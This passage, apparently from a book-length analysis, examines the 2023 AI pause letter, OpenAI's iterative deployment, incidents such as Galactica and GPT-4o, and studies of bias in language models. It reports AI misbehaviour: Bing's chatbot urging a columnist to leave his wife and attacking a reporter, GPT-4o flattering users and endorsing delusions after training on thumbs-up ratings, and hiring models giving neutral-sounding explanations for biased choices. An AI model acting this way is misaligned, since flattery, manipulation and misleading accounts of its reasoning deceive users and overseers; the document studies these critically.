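No company paused. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said six months later that he had not expected the letter to stop them. The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) pointed instead to hearings in the US Congress, meetings at the White House, a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law and polls showing public concern. It also recommended that developers should have to prove powerful systems safe to get a licence to deploy them. Such a licensing rule was much closer to what the critics of early release had wanted than a six-month halt to training.

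Marcus, who had signed the letter, gave it some credit for the new attention to AI policy, but he noted that the United States still had no AI law and that models still made things up. He mildly regretted signing because people kept misreading the letter as a call to ban all AI research. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, told Axios that the letter was "virtue signaling" and had hurt its authors' credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

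A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He welcomed the European Parliament's approval of the AI Act, a declaration on AI safety signed by 28 countries, and President Biden's order that developers share safety test results with the government. He concluded that regulation had made progress but the technology had moved faster.

It is unclear how much of that progress the letter caused. The institute said that UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, had used the letter to press governments for faster action on AI ethics. But the European law was already in preparation when the letter appeared, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 were alarming legislators independently of it. In September 2023 Aguirre was hopeful that the United States would pass legislation in 2024, but in December 2026 there was still no federal law requiring risk checks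 before release.

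## The case for releasing gradually and correcting from use

OpenAI argued that releasing a weak model early and correcting it based on how people use it is safer than trying to perfect it in private. It calls this policy iterative deployment. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), written before ChatGPT, describes how the policy worked for GPT-3. The company assessed a model's risks, gave it to a small group, and tested unfamiliar uses with a few customers. It limited how much customers could use the model and reviewed what had gone wrong before releasing it more widely.

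OpenAI followed only part of this procedure with ChatGPT. It had tried its earlier models on limited groups, but it made ChatGPT free and open to the public from the first day. A good argument for gradual release therefore does not necessarily justify that launch.

### What laboratories could not predict

OpenAI expected political disinformation to be a leading misuse of GPT-3 and designed its rules and monitoring around it. It ended up stopping hundreds of people and groups who were misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of the model's answers, because earlier propagandists had written long articles. When it tested longer text, it found that the cap had little effect on how often customers broke the rules, and it came to think that short posts might be the greater danger.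 OpenAI probably could not have learned this without customers.

These are the company's own examples, and it gave no count of each kind of misuse. It also admitted a failure it could have found without users. It had thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, so it filtered toxic text from the training data less aggressively than it might have.

Some faults in GPT-4 also remained after testing. On The Cognitive Revolution's *AI open letter debate, pausers + what scares us*, a pre-release tester praised OpenAI's six months of safety work but said a few of the original test prompts still produced the same bad behaviour after launch. A developer cannot justify a release by saying only users could have found a fault it already knew about.

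By 2026 OpenAI could predict some of a model's faults before release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how researchers took real conversations with an older model, removed its answer, and had the new model write another. They then counted how often the new answers showed any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5 from the rate after release. For a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages, that would mean a prediction of about 7 or 15. The method cannot measure faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, a rate that would still produce 5,000 faults in a billion messages.

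This result supports both sides. The method needs real conversations, which OpenAI has because it released earlier models. But a company with such conversations can find many of the next model's faults before releasing it. In November 2022 OpenAI already had more than two years of data from GPT-3 use, though requests from software developers may have been a poor guide to what the public would ask a chatbot.

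### Weak models before strong ones

In February 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* extended the policy to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that releasing gradually stronger models would let people work out what they want from AI, and let governments write rules, "while the stakes are relatively low". The company hoped to avoid having only one chance to get things right. Yudkowsky also feared having only one chance, but he wanted to stop training, whereas OpenAI wanted to practise on systems whose failures people would survive.

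Experience with deployed systems helps only if later systems fail in similar ways. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's new systems would always be similar enough to the old ones.

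The stakes looked low in February 2023. Aaronson wrote in *Should GPT exist?* that 100 million people had signed up for ChatGPT and that, as far as he knew, nobody had died because of it. The worst harms he could think of were cheating on term papers, emotional distress and "future shock". He feared that if critics treated every rude or wrong answer as a dangerous failure, the public would stop listening before serious dangers arrived. He also recalled the campaigners against nuclear power, who were sure they were saving the world but, in his view, worsened climate change by increasing the use of fossil fuels.

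Aaronson wrote less than three months after ChatGPT's launch, while he was working on safety at OpenAI. Families have since sued over deaths they link to chatbots. Deaths are also a poor measure of bias, since a count of them leaves out people who lose jobs because of a biased program. His nuclear example shows that caution can do harm, but not that holding back language models would have done so.

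Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, discussed the pause letter in April 2023 in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*. Ng thought a pause would do harm because a better model than GPT-4 would help people in education and health care. He said that models trained on human feedback were already much less toxic than GPT-3, and that more safety work would be better than a halt. LeCun said that nobody could design seatbelts before the car existed. The first cars had poor brakes and no seatbelts, he said, and people added safety measures as they learned.

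LeCun and Ng were defending research, not unrestricted release. LeCun wanted governments to regulate products, and he said a company should stop deploying one if a small trial revealed real harm. Ng wanted companies to release products "in a very controlled way". Rempel Garner and Marcus proposed something similar, but they wanted a regulator involved from the start, while LeCun expected regulation to develop over time, as it had for cars and aircraft.

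How much time society has to adjust depends on how fast the models improve. Ng spoke of AGI taking 30 to 50 years. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They also called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown "when needed". If models improve that quickly, releasing each one as soon as it is ready may give people too little time to adjust.

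### Hardware and ideas that accumulate during a halt

A halt to training doesn't stop engineers from designing faster chips or researchers from inventing better methods. When the halt ends, developers can use these advances all at once, so the next model may be a much larger jump than any before it. That would defeat the purpose of a gradual transition.

Suppose the computing power a fixed budget buys doubles every two years. After a four-year halt, developers could train a model with four times as much computing power for the same money. If better methods had also doubled what they got from each unit, the effective increase would be eightfold. After six months, the gain in computing power would be only about 19 percent. The argument is therefore weak against the Future of Life Institute's letter, unless the pause lasted for years. Yudkowsky's falling cap on computing power would partly avoid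 the problem.

A release pause would have had a similar effect on the public, even if laboratories had kept training at their usual pace, because the first chatbot people used would have been much more capable.

But releasing products can also speed up the accumulation, because a successful product attracts competitors and money for chips. Aaronson wrote that most of the people who contacted him were angry with OpenAI for starting a race with Google and others, and OpenAI itself listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment. Nobody can say with confidence whether pausing in 2023 would have led to a larger eventual jump than racing did.

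### What outsiders can study

Outside researchers cannot examine a model that a company keeps private. After GPT-3 became available, OpenAI offered subsidised access to researchers who wanted to study bias and misuse. If OpenAI had kept its models private, that research would have been left mostly to its own employees.

This is a good argument against secrecy but a weaker one for public release, because a company can give researchers access without opening the model to everyone. Meta tried this in February 2023 with Llama, which researchers had to apply to use. About a week later, somebody posted a link to its files online, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). A company that keeps the model on its own computers can give researchers access without that risk.

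Ng told LeCun that governments could force companies to switch off their servers if a model caused harm. That would work for ChatGPT, but nobody can switch off every copy of Llama. The case for correcting from use is much stronger for hosted models, since the developer can replace them for everyone.

Public access also gives outsiders only part of the evidence they need. OpenAI has acknowledged that independent evaluators generally cannot see real conversations, which are private, so the best evidence about a model's behaviour often stays with its developer. Outsiders can still do useful checks with public conversations, but the company has better data. When OpenAI's researchers tried their prediction method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the company's own recent data.

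### Galactica, Bing and GPT-4o

On 15 November 2022 Meta released a public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientists that it had trained partly on 48 million scientific papers. Galactica produced plausible but false scientific text, and some of it was offensive. Meta took the demonstration down on 17 November. VentureBeat's account does not include the number of users.

Pre-release tests could easily have caught this fault. Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online* quotes a report that a large body of research had already documented false and prejudiced output from such models. Ng (2022), in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, praised the research and the quick withdrawal, but wished Meta had first assessed Galactica more thoroughly, perhaps through limited-access trials.

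Meta removed the Galactica demonstration but left the code available, according to The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*. Meta didn't fix the model's tendency to invent facts. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat that Galactica invented less than other models and that people had mistaken a research project for a finished product. Meta learned to manage expectations and to publish a guide to responsible use. Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented facts, and millions of people kept using it.

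In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, codenamed Sydney, told a columnist to leave his wife and attacked a reporter who planned to publish their conversation. Microsoft had so far offered it only to early users, so it reached far fewer people than ChatGPT. Aaronson noted that some people were angry about how heavily Microsoft then restricted it. Microsoft reported correcting the problem within 24 hours, but that looks less impressive if, as Rempel Garner and Marcus wrote, people had met such behaviour months earlier. The small trial had revealed the problem by then, and Microsoft had apparently not acted on it.

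The GPT-4o case is the best documented. OpenAI rolled out an update to the model, ChatGPT's default, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions reports that it even supported delusions. OpenAI did not say how many people were affected, but ChatGPT probably had hundreds of millions of weekly users by then.

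OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the probable cause. Among other changes, the company had begun rewarding the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this reward probably weakened another that had kept flattery in check. By Sunday the company recognized the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

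OpenAI could have caught this one too. Its staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but the launch process had no test for it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched the update because the small number of users who had tried it liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The small trial failed because OpenAI measured the wrong thing. Users are less likely to report an answer that flatters them than one that insults them. A company that releases gradually still has to decide what to look for, and if it measures only satisfaction, a larger trial will produce more of the same misleading evidence.

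In all three cases the developer acted within days of a public outcry, which supports the claim that companies can correct hosted models quickly. But the developer did not need the general public to find the fault in any of these cases.

### Consent

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public", which no other industry would be allowed to do. People in a drug trial know they are in one, and someone independent of the company can stop it.

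Defenders of release reply that people chose to use ChatGPT and that OpenAI warned them it made mistakes. Aaronson thought some critics showed contempt for ordinary users by assuming that a chatbot would fool everyone except experts. He also asked who had given earlier entrepreneurs the right to introduce the printing press, electricity or cars.

Choosing to use a product is a kind of consent, but people cannot consent to a risk they have not heard about. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It later promised to announce such updates and to consider an extra round of testing by volunteers. Neither measure helps people who never use the model, such as a job applicant whose CV an employer feeds into it. As for Aaronson's question, earlier inventors also imposed risks on people who had not agreed to them, which is why governments eventually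 required licences, brakes and insurance for cars.

### When a gradual release should stop

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it would change its plans significantly if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, but it did not say how it would recognise that point. Two years later, *How we think about safety and alignment* attributed the company's caution over GPT-2 to an outdated belief that AGI would arrive suddenly, and said that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

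Miles Brundage, the first author of the company's 2022 post on misuse, had left OpenAI by then. He objected that GPT-2's stepwise release had already been iterative deployment. He also thought the new post set up a burden of proof under which the company would "just keep shipping" unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. This is a serious problem for the policy, because a company that learns mainly from use will seldom have such evidence before a release.

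In April 2026, Altman (2026) still called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in *Our principles*, but promised to err on the side of caution under uncertainty and relax limits as evidence came in. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. In September, OpenAI halted the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, said that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford also welcomed the decision, but wanted independent oversight of such choices.

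### Whether the corrections reached bias

Seeing its models in use did lead OpenAI to act on the most visible kind of prejudice. By 2022 it had built programs to detect hate speech and other forbidden content and used them to filter the training text of later models. It conceded that such filters can introduce harmful biases, as Bender and colleagues had found with lists of "bad" words.

There is much less evidence that use helped developers correct subtler bias. OpenAI developed InstructGPT while customers were using GPT-3, but it did not score significantly better than GPT-3 on the two stereotyping benchmarks. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, but did not mention bias.

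One reason may be that a single user can seldom see bias. Suppose a model recommends interviews for 60 percent of applicants with men's names and 55 percent of equally qualified applicants with women's names. Every answer may look reasonable by itself, so nobody has anything to report. A researcher would need about 1,500 CVs from each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

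Developers who wait for complaints will therefore miss much of this bias, however many people use the model. Researchers can test for it by giving a model the same CV under different names and comparing the answers. OpenAI could have done this before it released ChatGPT.

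## Would waiting have resolved the bias?

Testing a model for bias before release protects people only if developers can then fix what they find. Researchers have run similar tests on models from GPT-3 through 2026, and the results give a rough idea of what more time would have achieved. Some biases shrank or reversed, while others persisted across several generations.

### How researchers measure bias

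A simple way to test for bias is to give a model the start of a sentence about a group and tally how it completes the sentence. Researchers can also extend the name-swapping test for CVs to other details, such as the dialect of a message. They can vary how they describe the user to see whether the model treats users differently. To measure political slant, they ask the model survey questions or grade its written answers for one-sidedness.

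A model may also give different answers to the same prompt. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) cite a clinical program that did so in 8.7 percent of repeated pairs. A difference between two groups is little evidence of bias unless it is larger than this variation.

### Muslims and violence

In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had GPT-3 complete the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. Sixty-six completions contained a word from their list of violent terms, compared with 13 to 15 percent for Christians. The list was crude, since it included "shot" and would have counted an order for shots of vodka as violent. But the researchers used the same list for every religion, so its crudeness is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

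*Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) reports that GPT-3's developers had mentioned the association between Muslims and violence. Abid and his co-authors could weaken it by putting a compliment such as "Muslims are hard-working" before the prompt. The six most effective adjectives cut the share of violent continuations to 20 percent, but they also changed what the stories were about. After "Muslims are luxurious", the stories were often about money.

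Human feedback did more to reduce the bias. In *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) repeated the test on InstructGPT and found few violent continuations and only a weak bias. Violent continuations became several times more frequent when they used common names associated with each religion, revealing a significant bias against Muslims. ChatGPT's bias was many times stronger than InstructGPT's, however they worded the prompt.

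If OpenAI had promised in 2021 to wait until its model passed the original test, InstructGPT would have come close to passing in early 2022. But the improvement did not carry over to ChatGPT, so the promise would have achieved little unless it also applied to the next model.

### Dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, looked for prejudice that appears when nobody mentions race. *Nature* published the study later that year. The researchers paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English and asked 12 models about the writers. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream".

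When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 favoured words such as "intelligent" and "brilliant". For people who wrote in African American English, it favoured "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". The researchers also had models judge hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had written. The models convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1 percent of the others. For murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7 percent of those who used the dialect and 22.8 percent of the others. These trials were highly artificial, but they show that the prejudice can affect the decisions models make about people as well as the words they use to describe them.

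Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 showed that human feedback had reduced open racism but had little effect on bias against African American English. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the words the models linked to African Americans when the group was named rose from an average of −0.22 to 1.05. The words they linked to the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, which could easily be chance. Developers had been training and testing against open racism, so a company that held a model back to fix racism might well have declared success at this point.

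The prejudice has persisted in later models, though researchers have mostly looked for it in small or older ones. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found it in Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. It grew when a model processed both versions of a tweet together, as it might when ranking job applicants. Training a model to give both versions the same score reduced the gap for some traits, but not reliably in side-by-side comparisons.

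Some of the usual remedies may make this bias worse. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the filters that clean training text remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up at most 0.18 percent of the documents in major datasets. Reward models also tend to give text in this dialect lower scores.

### Hiring

The best evidence that waiting would have helped comes from hiring. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications for real American jobs. The applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, and the model had to decide whether to invite the applicant to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. Human employers had favoured them by 1.6 points in an earlier experiment with 108 large companies.

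None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names. Seven clearly favoured Black-sounding ones, by as much as 3.01 points, and most of the later models tested for sex bias favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

A company that had waited until mid-2024 could therefore have avoided the bias critics feared most, but it might have released a model with the opposite bias. A single model from 2023 is also weak evidence for a trend. Gao and his co-authors think later stages of training caused the change. If so, developers worked on bias while they were selling their models and facing public criticism. Nobody knows whether they would have worked as hard on it during a pause.

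Simple tests can also make a model look fairer than it is. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added details to hiring prompts that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent. Models that had seemed fair then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points, although every prompt warned against discrimination. In their written reasoning, the models gave neutral-sounding explanations for these decisions.

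Women can still do worse when the question is about pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions with the same work history. The male versions got estimates 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher on average. Part of the gap came from wording, because the researchers had described men with adjectives like "decisive" and women with adjectives like "empathetic". When they used identical wording on 300 CVs, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter.

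The newest models show less bias in response to names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic difference they measured, and an employer could address this order effect by shuffling the applications.

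### Medicine

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and repeated each with 32 patient backgrounds. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that the models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes. The models recommended mental-health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

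In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5, released more than a year after GPT-4o, on 500 cases and found no improvement in bias. GPT-5 recommended mental-health screening for every patient with certain LGBTQIA+ labels, whereas GPT-4o had recommended it for 41 to 73 percent of patients in comparable groups.

Young and Matthews, by contrast, tested 17 models on the treatment of pain. In their main set of models, they made 1,386 comparisons by race and sex and found no differences that remained significant after statistical correction. They were less certain about opioids, and in an earlier part of the study they could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than race or sex. Depending on that choice, the same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses.

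Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The service underestimated the urgency of 17.0 percent of cases with Black patients and 14.3 percent with white patients. The sample was so small that the true difference could lie anywhere from 8 points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them. The service also failed to direct patients to hospital in 52 percent of its responses to emergencies, though these involved only two medical conditions. A product could therefore pass a bias test and still be dangerous.

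The studies may disagree partly because they reveal a patient's identity in different ways. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that, across 14.8 million prompts, different cues for the same group, such as a name or a stated identity, had only partly overlapping effects on a model's answers.

### Political slant

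In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 57 to 63 percent of 1,540 survey questions. When the prompt presented the person asking as a conservative Republican, the answers moved to the right. The original lean may partly reflect a tendency to give answers that would please the presumed tester.

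A test's design can also change the score. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tried 300 versions of a political questionnaire on eight models in 14 languages. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the wording, language and answer format all changed the results significantly. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a study of 66 models, also concludes that the result depends on the test used.

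Companies have nevertheless reported progress. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models with about 500 questions, which covered 100 topics from five political angles each. GPT-5 graded the answers for faults such as covering only one side or presenting a political opinion as the model's own. GPT-5's own answers had bias scores about 30 percent lower than those of earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. Most questions to ChatGPT are not political, however, so this figure does not show how often its political answers are biased.

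Anthropic, which makes Claude, tests its models with pairs of requests from opposing political sides and checks whether the answers are equally good. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, noted that the company publicised its score while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke" AI. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the company acknowledged that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that models trained to follow human values will inevitably lean left. If that is right, a developer who waited for neutrality would never release a model.

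### What reduced bias and what went too far

Ferrara (2023), in *Should ChatGPT be Biased?*, expects some bias to persist even if developers choose training text more carefully, and notes that filters can miss biased material in such a large collection. Human feedback greatly reduced open prejudice but left dialect prejudice largely unchanged. Written principles give developers a standard to train and test against. OpenAI, for example, based its political test on its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, but did not show how much of GPT-5's improvement came from those principles.

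Karvonen and Marks got better results in hiring by changing a model's internal calculations. While a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, or vectors. The researchers compared the average vectors for prompts about different groups to find a direction, u, that tracked race or sex. They then replaced each vector v with

v′ = v + (b − v·u)u

where u has length 1, v·u measures how far v points in that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. After this change, the model has much less information about the group a candidate belongs to. The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Two models lost less than 0.5 percent on a test of general knowledge, and another family lost 1 to 3.7 percent. An employer cannot apply the method to a hosted model without access to its internals.

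Corrections can also go too far. In February 2024, when users asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers from 1943, some of the images it produced showed Black and Asian people in uniform. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where this made no sense. It stopped Gemini from making pictures of people while it worked on the problem.

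A similar fault is more dangerous in medicine. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) added a statement about equity to medical questions. Four leading commercial models then added demographic details that the questions had not mentioned, at an average rate of 49 percent. Across all 47 models in the study, a small share of these additions changed the answer to a wrong one.

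Very little of this research required a product used by millions. Abid and his co-authors worked with the limited access that OpenAI gave selected researchers, and anyone who can send prompts to a model can swap the names in them. Karvonen and Marks found their directions using invented scenarios. OpenAI took most of the sample requests for InstructGPT from customers of a restricted service. Only OpenAI's estimate of slant in real ChatGPT conversations needed a product in wide use. Researchers could therefore have done most of this work during a release pause, provided developers gave outsiders access to their models.

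### Why "no bias" has no single meaning

Even unlimited time would not settle what a fair model is. Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag patients who need a mental-health assessment. Let p be the share of a group who need one. The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of those patients whom the model misses. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of patients who do not need an assessment but get flagged anyway. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged patients who really need one. These quantities are tied together:

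FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from counting patients. The model correctly flags a share p(1 − FNR) of the group, and for each correct flag it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by 1 − p, the share who need no assessment, gives the false-positive rate. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in a 2017 study of programs that predict whether offenders will commit another crime.

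Now suppose that in both groups, 80 percent of the patients the model flags need an assessment (PPV = 0.8), and the model misses 20 percent of the patients who need one (FNR = 0.2). Half of the patients in group A need an assessment, compared with a fifth in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Need an assessment | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
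| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Do not need an assessment | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A patient in group A who does not need an assessment is four times as likely to be sent for one. The hospital could lower this error rate for group A to 0.05 and keep its flags equally reliable, but the model would then miss 80 percent of the patients in that group who need help. When the share of patients who need help differs between groups, all three measures can be equal only if the model never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone who needs help.

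Better models make the conflict smaller. If 95 percent of flags were right and the model missed 5 percent of patients in need, the false-positive rates would be 0.05 and about 0.01. Waiting might therefore have reduced the unfairness, but somebody would still have had to decide which inequality to accept. Swapping names would not reveal this problem, because a model can ignore a patient's group and still produce the unequal rates in the table.

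### A published limit for a named use

A developer or regulator could still have set a release condition for one use at a time. For example, it might have allowed a model to be sold for choosing job applicants only if a published test of identical CVs under different names showed interview rates differing by less than one percentage point in either direction. Based on the results of Gao and his co-authors, GPT-5.4-mini would have passed, but GPT-3.5 would have failed, and so would Llama 3.1 8B, which favoured Black-sounding names by 3.01 points.

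One point is an arbitrary limit, but a test needs some limit because large samples can reveal differences too small to matter. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, an audit of 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave women a better prognosis. The difference was statistically significant but only about 4 percent of one step on a five-point scale.

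This condition would have been practical in 2022. Economists had used the same method on human employers in 2004, and a test of 24,024 pairs measured GPT-3.5's gap to within about 0.3 points. However, Vohra and Ravikiran warn that an audit's result applies only to the format and wording tested, so an employer who asks for a ranking cannot rely on a test of yes-or-no answers. Young and Matthews recommend using several names for each group and testing every configuration people will use.

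Hofmann and colleagues call the use of language models in hiring and criminal justice "inherently problematic". On this view, unsolved bias is a reason to keep models out of some decisions permanently. Their dialect results support this, since a model could pass a test that mentions race openly and still rate people lower for the dialect they write in. Human supervision may not catch the error either. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with help from a biased AI and followed its advice up to 90 percent of the time.

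The case for a permanent ban is strong in criminal trials, where a mistake can take away someone's freedom or life and no test can cover every cue a model might react to. It is weaker in hiring, because human employers discriminate too and name tests have found no clear racial gap in the newest models. But one program can repeat the same mistake at thousands of companies. Gao and his co-authors recount that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its screening software discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Nearly all of the 500 largest American companies use that software.

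## Did it matter how little was understood?

Critics complained that language models do not understand language, and also that people do not understand how the models work. People often conflate these complaints, but either could be true without the other. A pocket calculator understands nothing, yet its engineers know exactly how it works. A human translator understands both languages, though nobody can trace a translation through the brain cells that produced it.

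### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They defined form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They wrote this relation as a set of pairs

M ⊆ E × I

where E contains expressions, I contains communicative intents (what speakers want to get across), and each pair (e, i) in M joins an expression to an intent it can evoke. To understand an expression is to work out the i behind the e. A program that only predicts text sees a great many expressions and never an intent, so it has nothing from which to learn the pairs.

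They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

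The octopus fools A for so long because A, like other readers of fluent text, supplies the meaning. Bender and Koller thought more text would not help the octopus, because people constantly have new things to say about a changing world. In *ChatGP-why* (2023), Bender replaced the octopus with a person who has unlimited time in the National Library of Thailand, but no books containing pictures or any language other than Thai. She argued that the person could learn Thai only by bringing in outside knowledge, for example by recognising a translation of a familiar book.

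### Replies to the octopus

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill objected that Bender and Koller had assumed words get their meaning from the things they refer to. There is no object to point at for "justice". A postage stamp could be made of glass or exist only online, because what makes it a stamp is its connection with payment, letters and delivery. A model can pick up such connections from text, because the people who wrote the text had them in mind. Piantadosi and Hill cited an experiment in which a model trained on text had recovered much of how colours relate to one another. They conceded that Bender and Koller's octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what one looks like. But people who don't know that water is H₂O also lack part of the meaning of "water", and the word still means something to them.

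Others think text can even reveal what words refer to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes how researchers can map the vectors a language model uses for words onto the vectors an image model uses for pictures, and then find the right visual concept from the word alone. In the same way, someone could match an unlabelled map to a table of distances between named towns. This shows that text carries a lot of information about the world. It is less clear that the octopus could learn what words refer to, because it has only the text and no pictures to match it to.

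The dispute also has a mathematical version, which *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises. A learner can imitate meaning from text alone if the language is transparent enough. When an expression's value can change with context, as with "here" and "she", the task can become impossible for any program. This supports Bender and Koller in the worst case, but it does not establish how close a program can get with ordinary English.

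The argument is also narrower than people often suppose. Bender and Koller accepted that a model might learn some meaning from photographs, or from conversations labelled as successful or unsuccessful. The ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT somewhat resembled those labels, so the argument applied fully to GPT-3 and perhaps only partly to ChatGPT. Developers have since built models that also process images. Bender nevertheless presented the octopus thought experiment again in a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*.

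### Proofs and coffee mugs

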